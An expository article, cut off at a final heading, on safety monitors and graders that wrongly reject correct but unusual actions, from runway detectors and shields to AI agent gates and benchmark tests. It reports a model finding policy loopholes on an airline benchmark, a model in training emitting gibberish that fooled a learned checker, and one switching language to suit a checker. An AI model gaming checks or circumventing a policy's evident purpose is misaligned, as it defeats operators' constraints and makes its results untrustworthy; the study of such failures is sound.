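# Rule-based safety monitors that reject correct but unconventional actions

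## How a safety check comes to reject a better action

A runtime monitor is a check, separate from the system it watches, that examines each action the system proposes and can block, delay or replace it. Any of these interventions is called a veto. Firewalls, operating systems, aircraft controls, stock exchanges and hospital prescribing software contain such monitors. So do AI agents, which use a language model to send e-mail, move money or edit files for a user. The fallback is what happens after a veto, which may be a default action, control by a weaker system, a human decision or nothing.

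Many monitors apply rules that people wrote in advance, based on their experience of what goes wrong. Each rule adds a delay of milliseconds, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for AI agents. But a rule can also block an unusual action that is safe and better than the standard one. Blocking an action that would have done no harm is a wrongful veto, or false positive.

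When an AI agent proposes a tool call, which is a request to run a function such as a bank transfer with the recipient and sum filled in, the surrounding software passes the call to the safety monitor before running it. This order matters because nobody can recall a transfer or an e-mail once it has gone. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, models the monitor as a gate that receives the record of actions already carried out, the proposed action and the scores of any automatic judges, and returns a decision to allow the action, block it or substitute another. In machines that steer by camera, the monitor may work a step earlier, checking the images that enter a neural network or the detections that leave it before the controls act on them.

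### From an expert's experience to a rule

In traditional safety engineering, analysts study the hazards of a whole system, and domain experts turn the findings into formal properties that a monitor can verify. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice and applies it to a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during a landing. The rule accepts a picture only if the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a path 2.2 to 3.8 degrees below the horizontal, with no more than 10 degrees of roll to either side, and within similar limits for the remaining angles.

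Experience can also be written into a rule as a forbidden pattern. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a program that may not send any message after it has read a file. A rule may instead require a sequence, such as a login before any access to records. Rule writers can also draw on existing rules. The driving monitor in *ProbGuard* (Poskitt and Sun, 2025), for example, takes its conditions from a collection of traffic rules. Rules learned from data also come from experience. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor trained as a set of readable if-then rules, each built around a typical case such as clear weather on a city street by day. An expert can supply the first cases by hand.

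None of these rules tests for harm itself, and Schneider's example shows why. The harm is a leak of secret information, and whether a run leaks information depends on what the program would have done in other runs with other secrets. A monitor observes only one run, so the engineer forbids sending after reading, a stricter rule that the monitor can check. A program that reads a public timetable and then sends a greeting breaks this rule but leaks nothing. Schneider warned that stricter rules can reject harmless runs in this way, and pointed to the extreme case of a policy that forbids every run and is therefore never violated.

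The rule, then, tests a proxy, and its authors trusted the proxy because it had gone together with harm among the actions they knew. Ordinary harmless actions seldom trip it, since a rule that blocked them daily would bring complaints and somebody would adjust it. Nobody makes that adjustment for actions that nobody has yet proposed. An unconventional action, meaning one unlike those the authors had in mind, is more likely to fall outside the limits, and out there the link between the proxy and harm is untested. The action may be worse than the standard one or better, and the rule returns the same answer for both. (Graders of AI agents have made the same mistake, as when a test failed an airline booking because the agent had solved the customer's problem by a route the test's authors had not foreseen.)

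In the runway experiment, the threshold rule did little better than rejecting the same number of pictures at random. Dario and colleagues ran the network on 2,212 test pictures, and it erred on 20.2% of them. The rule rejected 20.5% of the pictures, and the network had erred on about 22% of those. The experts had reasonably expected the network to do worse outside the limits, because it had trained only on pictures taken inside them, but it worked almost as well outside.

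A second monitor in the same experiment tested directly for unfamiliar pictures by comparing four statistics of each picture, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with the range found in the training pictures. When the team added heavy artificial fog, this monitor rejected 95% of the pictures, although the network still located the runway correctly in 71% of them. Dario and colleagues accept that rate because they consider such disturbances rare. They may be right for landings, but the argument is weaker for a system valued for doing unfamiliar things well. The experiment showed only that the monitor rejected correct detections. It did not compare those detections with whatever the aircraft would have used instead.

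### Counting wrongful vetoes

Three measures of a monitor's accuracy are easy to confuse. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions the monitor blocks. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Precision is the share of vetoes that stopped a harmful action.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 actions and somebody knows the true nature of each.

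| Kind of action (invented figures) | Proposed | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Ordinary and harmless | 9,800 | 49 | 0.5% |
| Unconventional and better | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 159 | 1.6% |

The monitor misses 20% of harmful actions. It also blocks 79 of the 9,900 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 0.8%. But it blocks 30% of the better actions, sixty times the rate for ordinary ones. The better actions make up 1% of harmless actions and 38% of wrongful vetoes. The monitor's precision is 80 out of 159, so about half of its vetoes are wrong.

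An audit would probably miss the problem. A random sample of 500 harmless actions would contain about five unconventional ones, of which the monitor would have blocked one or two. To find the 30% rate, somebody has to pick out the unconventional actions and establish that they were better, either by carrying them out or by asking a competent judge. That is expensive, which is one reason most published rates concern harmless actions in general.

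Precision also depends on how often harm occurs. If the number of harmful actions in the example falls from 100 to 10 while the monitor's rates stay the same, the monitor makes 8 correct vetoes and the same 79 wrongful ones. Its precision drops to 9% only because the system it checks has become safer.

All this assumes a hard stop, which the person or system cannot override alone. Some monitors instead issue a soft alert, which the user may dismiss, as prescribers do with many hospital drug alerts. The share of alerts that users dismiss, called the override rate, is a poor guide to the false-positive rate. If the 159 vetoes above were soft alerts and users dismissed 120 of them, the override rate would be 75%. But only 79 of the alerts were wrong, so users must have dismissed at least 41 correct ones.

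### When a veto pays

A monitor that is wrong half the time may still be well worth having. Let p be the chance that a flagged action is harmful, H the loss that a veto avoids if it is, and G the gain that a veto forgoes if it is not, with both H and G measured relative to the fallback. Allowing the action is then worth (1 − p)G − pH on average, and blocking it is worth zero. Blocking pays when pH is greater than (1 − p)G, which rearranges to

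p > G/(G + H).

This is an instance of a general principle that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states for automatic classifiers: choose the decision with the lowest expected loss, given the probabilities. Medicine has an older version, which *The threshold model revisited* traces to Pauker and Kassirer. They asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives that probability as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit and harm are those of treatment. This is the same as the formula for a veto, with H as the veto's benefit and G as its harm.

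With H = 99 and G = 1, the threshold is 1%. If G rises to 11, the threshold rises to 10%. A more capable system whose proposed actions beat the fallback by a wider margin therefore justifies a looser monitor, other things being equal. But other things often change too. If the system's capacity for damage has grown in step with its usefulness, so that H has also risen elevenfold, to 1,089, the threshold is back at 1%. And if H is a million, the same rise in G moves the threshold only from about 0.0001% to about 0.0011%. No monitor estimates probabilities that finely, so in practice a monitor would block on any real suspicion in either case.

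One can also use the formula to infer from a threshold how someone weighs the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, whoever sets a monitor to block actions at a 1% risk of harm treats a missed harm as 99 times as bad as blocking a good action, even if no one stated that ratio.

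In the invented example, suppose H is 99, and G is 1 for an ordinary action and 11 for a better one. The correct vetoes save 80 × 99 = 7,920. The wrongful vetoes lose 49 on ordinary actions and 330 on the 30 better ones, or 379 in all. The monitor is well worth keeping, and would remain worth keeping unless H fell below about 4.7. But 87% of the loss comes from vetoing better actions, so anyone retuning the monitor should look at those vetoes first.

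p is hard to estimate for a particular action. The 50% precision is an average over everything the monitor flags, and it may not hold for unconventional actions, which have little or no record from which to estimate p. Designers who cannot estimate p tend to choose a limit that leaves a safety margin. A monitor's conservatism is the distance between its limits and the actual boundary of what is safe.

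G depends on the fallback as much as on the action. If a competent reviewer looks at each veto and releases the good actions a minute later, G is only the value lost to the delay plus the value of the reviewer's time, so a strict monitor does little harm. If there is no fallback, a veto loses the whole value of the action. Blocking actions can also produce a net gain. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark for AI agents on which blocking raised the rate of completed tasks, because the blocked actions would have silently corrupted records the agent needed later.

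Blocking also changes what the system does next, which the simple formula leaves out. Ray adds a term for this, Γ, which is the expected later loss after a block minus the expected later loss after permission. In the notation used here, the rule becomes to block if pH − (1 − p)G is at least Γ, which gives a threshold for p of (G + Γ)/(G + H). If a blocked agent tends to try again by a worse route, so that Γ is 4, then with H = 99 and G = 1 the threshold rises from 1% to 5%. Ray proves that error rates on a fixed list of actions cannot reveal this effect, even when combined with records of the unmonitored system. Two systems can look identical in such data even though, after a veto, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Telling them apart requires a rerun with the monitor on.

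Ray did such reruns with a small language-model agent, using 949 episodes in each condition. Without a gate, the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks. It completed 24.3% with a gate that blocked 12% of calls and 18.0% with one that blocked 78%. Ray says the stricter gate achieved its safety by over-blocking.

### Soundness and transparency

Computer scientists who study runtime enforcement want a monitor to be sound and transparent. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) calls a monitor sound if everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeyed the rule.

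A monitor can easily be sound and still interfere with a system that already follows the rule. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) considers a server that must answer each request before it accepts another. A monitor that suppresses every request covered by the rule is sound, because no violation can then occur, but it also blocks requests to a server that has always answered properly. A better monitor suppresses a request only if the previous one is still unanswered, which prevents violations without affecting a server that follows the rule.

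However, *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) points out that transparency protects only systems that always obey the rule. If a system can break the rule at some point, transparency places no limit on how much the monitor interferes with it. The paper therefore adds a stronger condition, eventual transparency. This gap matters for AI agents because few people would claim that an agent never errs.

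Both demands are defined in terms of the written rule. A perfectly transparent monitor for Schneider's ban on sending after reading blocks the harmless greeting every time, and the theory counts this as correct enforcement. A wrongful veto can therefore occur either because the monitor misapplies its rule or because the rule forbids something harmless. A proof of transparency rules out only the first cause.

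Some rules admit no monitor that is both sound and transparent. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor cannot determine whether the confirmation will come. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the rule is broken and the money is gone. If it blocks a payment that would have been confirmed, it has blocked good behaviour. Schneider had shown that monitors that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation occurs at a definite point and cannot be repaired by any later action. Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor that can also hold actions back and release them later can enforce more rules. If the payment can wait, such a monitor could hold it until the confirmation arrived and then send both.

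Aceto and colleagues describe a case in which a monitor cannot observe enough to tell whether a system breaks a rule. A system satisfies their rule if it lacks at least one of two abilities, taking a request or sending an answer. A monitor that observes a system taking a request cannot tell whether the system could have sent an answer instead. If the monitor suppresses both actions, it stops systems that break the rule but also blocks a compliant system that can only take requests.

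When applying a rule takes judgement, a monitor has to trade missed harms against false positives. For example, a ban on e-mailing personal data to strangers requires something to judge what counts as personal data, and any such judge makes mistakes. Ray shows that for a given body of information, each miss rate has a lowest attainable false-positive rate. No combination of rules using the same information can get below it, though better information can. Ray also tested 23 automatic judges on 132 short instructions, 97 of them legitimate and 35 harmful. With a calibration meant to let through at most 10% of harmful instructions, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, blocked 78% of the legitimate ones. With a 5% target, the calibration procedure set every judge to block everything. The small sample accounts for much of this, because each calibration had only 17 or 18 harmful examples, too few to certify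 a 5% miss rate without blocking everything. But real deployments also have few examples of rare harms.

### What a monitor costs in use

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of measures for machine-learning systems. Safety gain is the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it. Residual hazard is the remaining safety gap between the monitored system and one whose perception never errs. Availability cost is how much the monitor reduces the system's progress on its task. All three are averages over the situations the system meets, and safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system.

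If the evaluator counts right and wrong predictions equally, availability cost divided by the share of correct predictions is the false-positive rate, and residual hazard divided by the share of wrong predictions is the miss rate. The definitions also allow the evaluator to weight each case by its consequences, which makes a large difference for better actions. In the invented example, the monitor blocks 0.8% of harmless actions. If each better action has a value of 11 and each ordinary one a value of 1, the harmless actions are worth 10,900 in total, and the blocked ones account for 379 of that, or 3.5%.

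Guerin and colleagues found an even wider gap in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the team ran the scene 53 times with various faults in the camera image, such as smoke, glare or missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast fell below a threshold or if a detected object appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. Its frame-by-frame results looked excellent, with an availability cost of 0.065. But when the team measured what happened to the car, the monitor had prevented half of the accidents and reduced availability by 80%. Part of that reduction arose because a stop ended the run, so one false alarm removed every later frame, whereas a real car could drive on. Even so, the frame-by-frame results had left out nearly all of the lost availability. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024)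 accordingly stresses evaluating monitors within the whole system. It describes work that runs the same scenarios with and without the monitor to count both the failures it prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

Guerin and colleagues' other experiment concerned a drone that has lost its position over a city and must land at once. A network labels the parts of a camera image and proposes landing zones free of roads and buildings. The monitor examines each zone again at higher resolution and rejects it if it finds a forbidden patch. If it rejects every zone, the fallback is to stop the motors and open a parachute wherever the drone is. The monitor achieved a safety gain of 0.805 when scored on the unsafe zones it caught. The researchers then used the true labels of each image to score where the drone would land with and without the monitor, and the gain fell to 0.108. In some cases the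 gain was negative, because the monitor had rejected a good zone and the drone landed somewhere worse.

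## Graders and tests that fail correct but unexpected solutions

A grader judges work after it is finished and blocks nothing, so it is not a runtime monitor. It belongs here because it too is a fixed check, written in advance, that people apply to very capable systems. Its mistakes are also easier to study. After a veto nobody sees what the action would have done, whereas a failed solution is still there to inspect, and several teams have gone back and inspected them. The grader's counterpart to a wrongful veto is a wrongful rejection, which fails a correct solution. (Papers on graders usually call this a false negative, because they treat "correct" as the positive result. It corresponds to what is here called a false positive.)

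### Claude Opus 4.5 and the basic economy ticket

In November 2025 Anthropic released the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and reported its results on τ²-bench, a benchmark that researchers also use to test policies enforced on agents' tool calls. In the benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. The airline policy forbade flight changes on basic economy bookings, but one customer with such a booking needed to fly two days later. The model found in the policy that customers could change cabin on any booking and could change flights on bookings in other cabins. It proposed upgrading the customer first and then moving the flight, and noted that this would cost more. The task counted as failed because the scoring rubric required a refusal.

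Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and attributed the failing score to a benchmark whose designers had not anticipated it. It added that in other contexts, a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or objective in an unintended way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report on the model's tests, was more reserved. It described the upgrade route as "a policy-compliant path to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". It also reported that the model had canceled a booking and made a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a "modification". Nobody had instructed the model to look for such routes, but it kept finding them at several stages of its training.

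Anthropic then wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks and submitted the fixes to the benchmark's authors.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 looked no better than Sonnet 4.5, but on the corrected ones it leads by about ten points. The whole difference can't be credited to the loopholes, because the corrections also fix other faults in the tasks and their grading, and the older Opus 4.1 gained almost 15 points from them. Anthropic made both Opus 4.5 and the corrections, and it advised against using the airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

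### Whether a solution is an exploit

The case illustrates the main objection to looser checks, which is that an unconventional solution may succeed only because it exploits a gap in the rules. The airline's policy permitted each step and did not mention the sequence, so its text cannot settle whether this solution did. A real improvement on the standard procedure would also be a series of permitted steps that the policy's writers had not combined. A grader cannot distinguish the two by checking each step against the text, which passes both, or by insisting on a refusal, which fails both.

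Other evidence can separate them, and the most useful is the rule's purpose. Suppose the airline forbids changes so that customers who want flexibility will pay for it. A customer who upgrades and keeps the better seat has paid, as the airline wanted. The model also found a second sequence, in which the customer downgrades again after moving the flight. That customer ends up with a changed basic economy ticket, which the policy rules out, and has paid nothing for the change if the airline refunds the fare difference. The policy's text permits both sequences, but the supposed purpose permits only the first. If the airline instead wants to be certain how many people will be on each flight, both sequences defeat that purpose.

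The rubric called for a refusal, but its writers may not have considered the upgrade route, so it is weak evidence of the policy's purpose. When Anthropic tested a version of the policy that made clear the intent was to prevent any path to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes. This is good evidence that the model would respect a purpose it had been told, and it suggests that rewriting a rule can take less effort than arguing over its verdicts. It does not establish what the original policy was for, and rewriting helps only with gaps that somebody has already noticed.

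Consent is also evidence, provided it comes from the party that stands to lose. Here that was the airline, not the customer, who would presumably have been glad to agree. At a real service desk, the agent could ask a supervisor to approve the route before booking anything, with only a short delay, but in a simulation there is no airline to ask.

A real airline could test the actual effect of the upgrade route by allowing it for a month and looking at its revenue and empty seats. One booking would reveal little, since any harm would come from repetition, and an agent that has found a gap can offer it to every customer it serves. No money changed hands on the benchmark, and nobody measured whether the route was better for the customer and airline together than a refusal, or even whether it was harmless.

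The objection is therefore right that a solution shouldn't be allowed merely because it breaks no written rule, but the refusal may still have been wrong. When the rule's author can be reached, it is sensible to hold the action and ask them.

### Tests that fail working programs

Software gives firmer evidence, because a bug report describes what a repair should do and engineers can check whether a program does it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the unrepaired code. Its repair must pass hidden tests, most of which the project's developers wrote to accompany one particular human solution. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidate tasks, each reviewed by three engineers, and discarded those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

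OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that found material faults in the tests for 59.4% of them. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team confirmed any problem they raised. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair did not need. One such task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working repair that uses any other name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description had not requested. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests cover that fault and two others. The other 5.1% with faults had assorted problems.

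The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which make up 27.6% of the whole set. OpenAI picked them because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct programs are one cause of such failures, so the selection was bound to include a disproportionate share of faulty tests. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks. If the other 362 tasks are all sound, the rate for the whole set is 16.4%, and 9.8% for tests that are too strict about implementation. The true figures by OpenAI's standard may be somewhat higher, since the audit did not examine those 362 tasks.

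In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated that between 5% and 10% of the whole set was faulty, compared with the 16.4% that follows from OpenAI's count. They took 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. They then extended that rate to the other unsolved tasks and to those that only one or two of the systems had solved. OpenAI also looked at hard tasks and found 59% of them faulty. Part of the gap may come from OpenAI's procedure, in which a problem raised by any one of six or more reviewers went forward for confirmation. Part of it must come from different judgements about how much a programmer can fairly infer from a vague report.

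Neither figure is strictly a false-rejection rate, which would be the share of correct programs that the tests fail. A faulty test can reject a correct program but still pass one that matches the expected repair, and OpenAI found that this favours models that remember that repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's published history.

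OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Unlike the 59.4%, this is a share of the whole public set, though reviewers did not check the tasks that the filter had not flagged.

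The 30% covers several kinds of fault, and only over-strict tests closely resemble a rule that blocks a good but unusual action. Some task descriptions omit a requirement that the tests enforce, and others point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Competent work also fails in these cases, but bad instructions are the cause, and they affect conventional and unconventional solutions alike. Tests with low coverage have the opposite effect and pass incomplete repairs. The engineers identified low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the public set, and the agents in 4.1%. Excluding these tasks leaves 24.7% by the engineers' count and 23.3% by the agents', so on either count nearly a quarter of the tasks have a main fault that can fail a sound solution. Over-strict tests are the main fault in some of these.

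Such faults can distort safety decisions as well as rankings. OpenAI uses coding scores when it decides whether a model is safe to release, and a test that fails working programs makes a model look less capable than it is.

### Answer checkers in mathematics

In reinforcement learning, the grader's verdict is the reward, so wrongly rejecting an answer also affects the model's later behaviour. In mathematics, the grader is often a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference using fixed rules. These programs can reject correct answers written in a different form, such as "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours".

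In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on four sets of training problems. They used GPT-4o's judgments as the ground truth, and these agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest set. One checker rejected more than half of the correct answers to general science questions. With the same checker, the most capable models had 8% of their correct answers rejected, clearly more than weaker models did. Huang and colleagues explain that capable models solve the complicated problems, whose answers can take many forms.

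*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure. The researchers collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and had two language models judge each one again. Both models judged 87,000 of the answers (38.5%) correct, and the researchers disagreed with one of the 200 they checked by hand. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, while the 14% from Huang and colleagues is a share of correct answers, so the two figures do not conflict. For a monitor, the 14% corresponds to a false-positive rate, and the 38.5% implies a precision of about 61%.

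Both teams trained models with GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, and its arithmetic shows how rejections do damage. The model answers each problem several times, say eight. Each answer receives a reward r of 1 or 0, and the method computes its advantage,

A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation).

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one answer in eight is correct and the checker rejects it. All eight rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from a problem it had solved. If four are correct and the checker rejects one of them, the mean reward is 3/8, the rejected answer has a negative advantage, and training makes a correct solution less likely. Xu and colleagues found that the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all answers during training.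 Early on, it rejected all eight answers for half of the problems, though only 35% of the problems had no correct answer.

Their remedy, TinyV, is a small language model that re-examines only the answers that the rules reject, which adds about 6% overhead to training. On a benchmark of answers that are hard to verify, it raised one model's final score from 58.6% to 68.7%. That is close to a best case, because the researchers chose both the training problems and the benchmark for being prone to wrongful rejection. Averaged over four benchmarks, the gain was 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for another, and on some benchmarks the score fell slightly. Three of the four benchmarks used the same rule-based checker for marking, so they may understate the gain. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points from a similar arrangement, but training took 25.7% longer.

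A second checker can also accept wrong answers. Huang and colleagues trained a small model specifically for checking, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of examples, but it then failed in use. After about 450 rounds, the model under training began producing a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish, which the checker accepted as correct. Its rewards rose sharply while its real accuracy fell, so the loophole objection was right in this case. A checker that gave only a verdict, with no written reasoning, resisted this kind of manipulation, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's independent assessment.

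Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and give a simple measure of how much of the training signal survives them. If a is the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and r the share of correct answers that it rejects, random errors scale the signal by

J = 1 − a − r.

In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.90. A language model judging the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. Replacing the strict rules with that judge would have increased both error rates. The formula assumes that errors are random, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous than their frequency suggests. Wrongful rejections are usually less harmful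 and mostly slow learning or lower the final score, but they can still teach a model to suit the checker. In one experiment, a checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to reply in Chinese.

All these rejected answers restated the reference answer in other words, so they were as good as the reference but no better. The studies therefore measure the harm of failing correct work, but not the harm of failing work that is better than the reference.

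### When the answer key is wrong

In one case from theoretical physics, the rejected answer was better. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Formulas are hard to check because they can be written in many equivalent ways, so they specified values for the quantities in each problem to make the answer a number. After the final runs, they still found two problems that had not fully specified which conventions to use, and they widened the answer key to accept the conventions the models had chosen.

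OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, using web search and computing tools, at first appeared to have got several of the problems wrong. The team went back to the specialists who had supplied those problems, and in all but one case the specialist found a subtle error in the original solution. With the solutions corrected, the model scored 49 out of 50. The one problem it missed, which no model solved, asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. The intended solution to that problem is itself unconventional, because it depends on some play on the question's wording.

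In this case, an expert was willing to rework a calculation and established that the rejected answer was better than the standard one. This was possible because the question had a definite answer. The specialists' errors came to light only because the model disagreed with them. If the model had made the same mistake, the answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check.

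## Learned controllers confined to limits set by engineers

A car needs a new command every fraction of a second and a cooling plant needs one every few minutes, so a monitor that rejects a command must supply another. Engineers therefore design the rejection rule and the fallback together. They can also often calculate where danger begins, so they can measure how conservative a monitor is.

Many of these controllers now learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and comes to prefer actions that bring higher rewards. An agent learning this way will eventually try something dangerous, so engineers may put a monitor between the agent and the machine both during and after training.

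### A trusted controller in reserve

In the 1990s Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon University described the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified with a simple, trusted one that is usually less efficient. The system carries out the complex controller's command if the command is expected to leave the machine in a state from which the simple controller can keep it safe. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

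In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) use a monitor and a backup controller to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. Before a command from the learned controller takes effect, the monitor simulates it and then up to 100 further steps under the backup controller, which pushes back in proportion to the tilt. If the simulated pendulum passes the limit at any point, the backup takes over at once. A weaker backup makes the monitor block more commands, because the monitor rejects any command that leads to a position from which the backup can't recover, even if the learned controller would have recovered unaided.

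### Computing which actions to block

A shield removes unsafe actions from an agent's choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to construct one in three steps. First, engineers write down the safety rule and a coarse model of the environment, which lists what might happen after each action but gives no probabilities. Second, a program treats the model as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst outcome on the list. It removes the states that break the rule, then keeps removing states from which the opponent can force the agent into a removed state, until no more qualify. The agent can stay safe indefinitely from every remaining state. Third, the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are remaining states.

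One example is a hot-water tank that must stay below 100 litres and never run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out per second whether the valve is open or closed. After any change, the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds. Within these rules, the agent has to learn when to fill the tank to save heating energy. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres.

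Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at 95 litres. The shield blocks this because the tank could hold anywhere from 95 to 101 litres three seconds later. If 1.5 litres a second flow in and 0.5 flow out, the level reaches only 98, and the veto was wrongful. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that for every action it blocks, some environment that fits the model could turn that action into a violation. Like a proof of transparency, this guarantee is only as good as what the engineers wrote down. If they doubled the assumed inflow to be safe, they would get a much stricter shield with the same proof.

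The fallback can reduce the loss from a veto. In one version, the agent ranks several actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one, so the agent loses only the difference in value between its first choice and a lower one. When Alshiekh and colleagues tested this on a robot that had to avoid walls and a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for vetoes found the best path. Agents that named a single action, or that lost reward whenever the shield corrected them, ended up with a worse path.

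### The margin in a braking rule

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop, ignoring the time it takes to react. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 25 metres. A monitor whose designers assumed 4 m/s² demands 50. If the car is 40 metres from an obstacle and still travelling at 20 m/s, the monitor intervenes, although the car has 15 metres to spare. It blocks every safe approach between 25 and 50 metres.

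A monitor can wrongly veto actions even when its designers made no mistake. On a wet road, 4 m/s² may be all that the tyres can deliver, and someone who has to choose one figure for all roads will choose the low one, which is too strict on dry roads. If a sensor could tell wet roads from dry ones, the monitor could use a separate figure for each, which would remove wrongful vetoes without allowing more collisions. Raising the single figure to 6 m/s² would also remove some wrongful vetoes, but it would cause collisions in the rain.

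The margin slows the car more on some tasks than on others. The delay is small for a single stop. A car that brakes gently from 50 metres takes 5 seconds to stop, and one that drives on and brakes hard from 25 metres takes 3.75 seconds. But where a driver never has more than 40 metres of clear road, the assumed braking of 4 m/s² limits the car to 17.9 m/s for the whole journey, while a car that actually brakes at 8 m/s² could safely travel at 25.3 m/s.

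### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, which human operators then applied. By 2018 a successor controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discarded any action in which it had low confidence and checked its choice against a list of constraints defined by the operators. It then sent the action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it again against its own constraints. If the AI broke a constraint, the plant automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also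 leave AI control at any time and return to the ordinary rules.

The confidence test probably affected unconventional actions most, since the predictions of a network trained on past operation tend to be least certain for settings nobody has tried. Some unusual strategies still passed. The system learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling and surprised the operators. They had already learned from the earlier recommendation system to spread the load over more machines rather than fewer.

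The improvement over the plants' historical efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. DeepMind had confined the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao do not report how many actions the checks rejected, or how much more energy a wider range would have saved.

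### Wrongful vetoes in two commercial buildings

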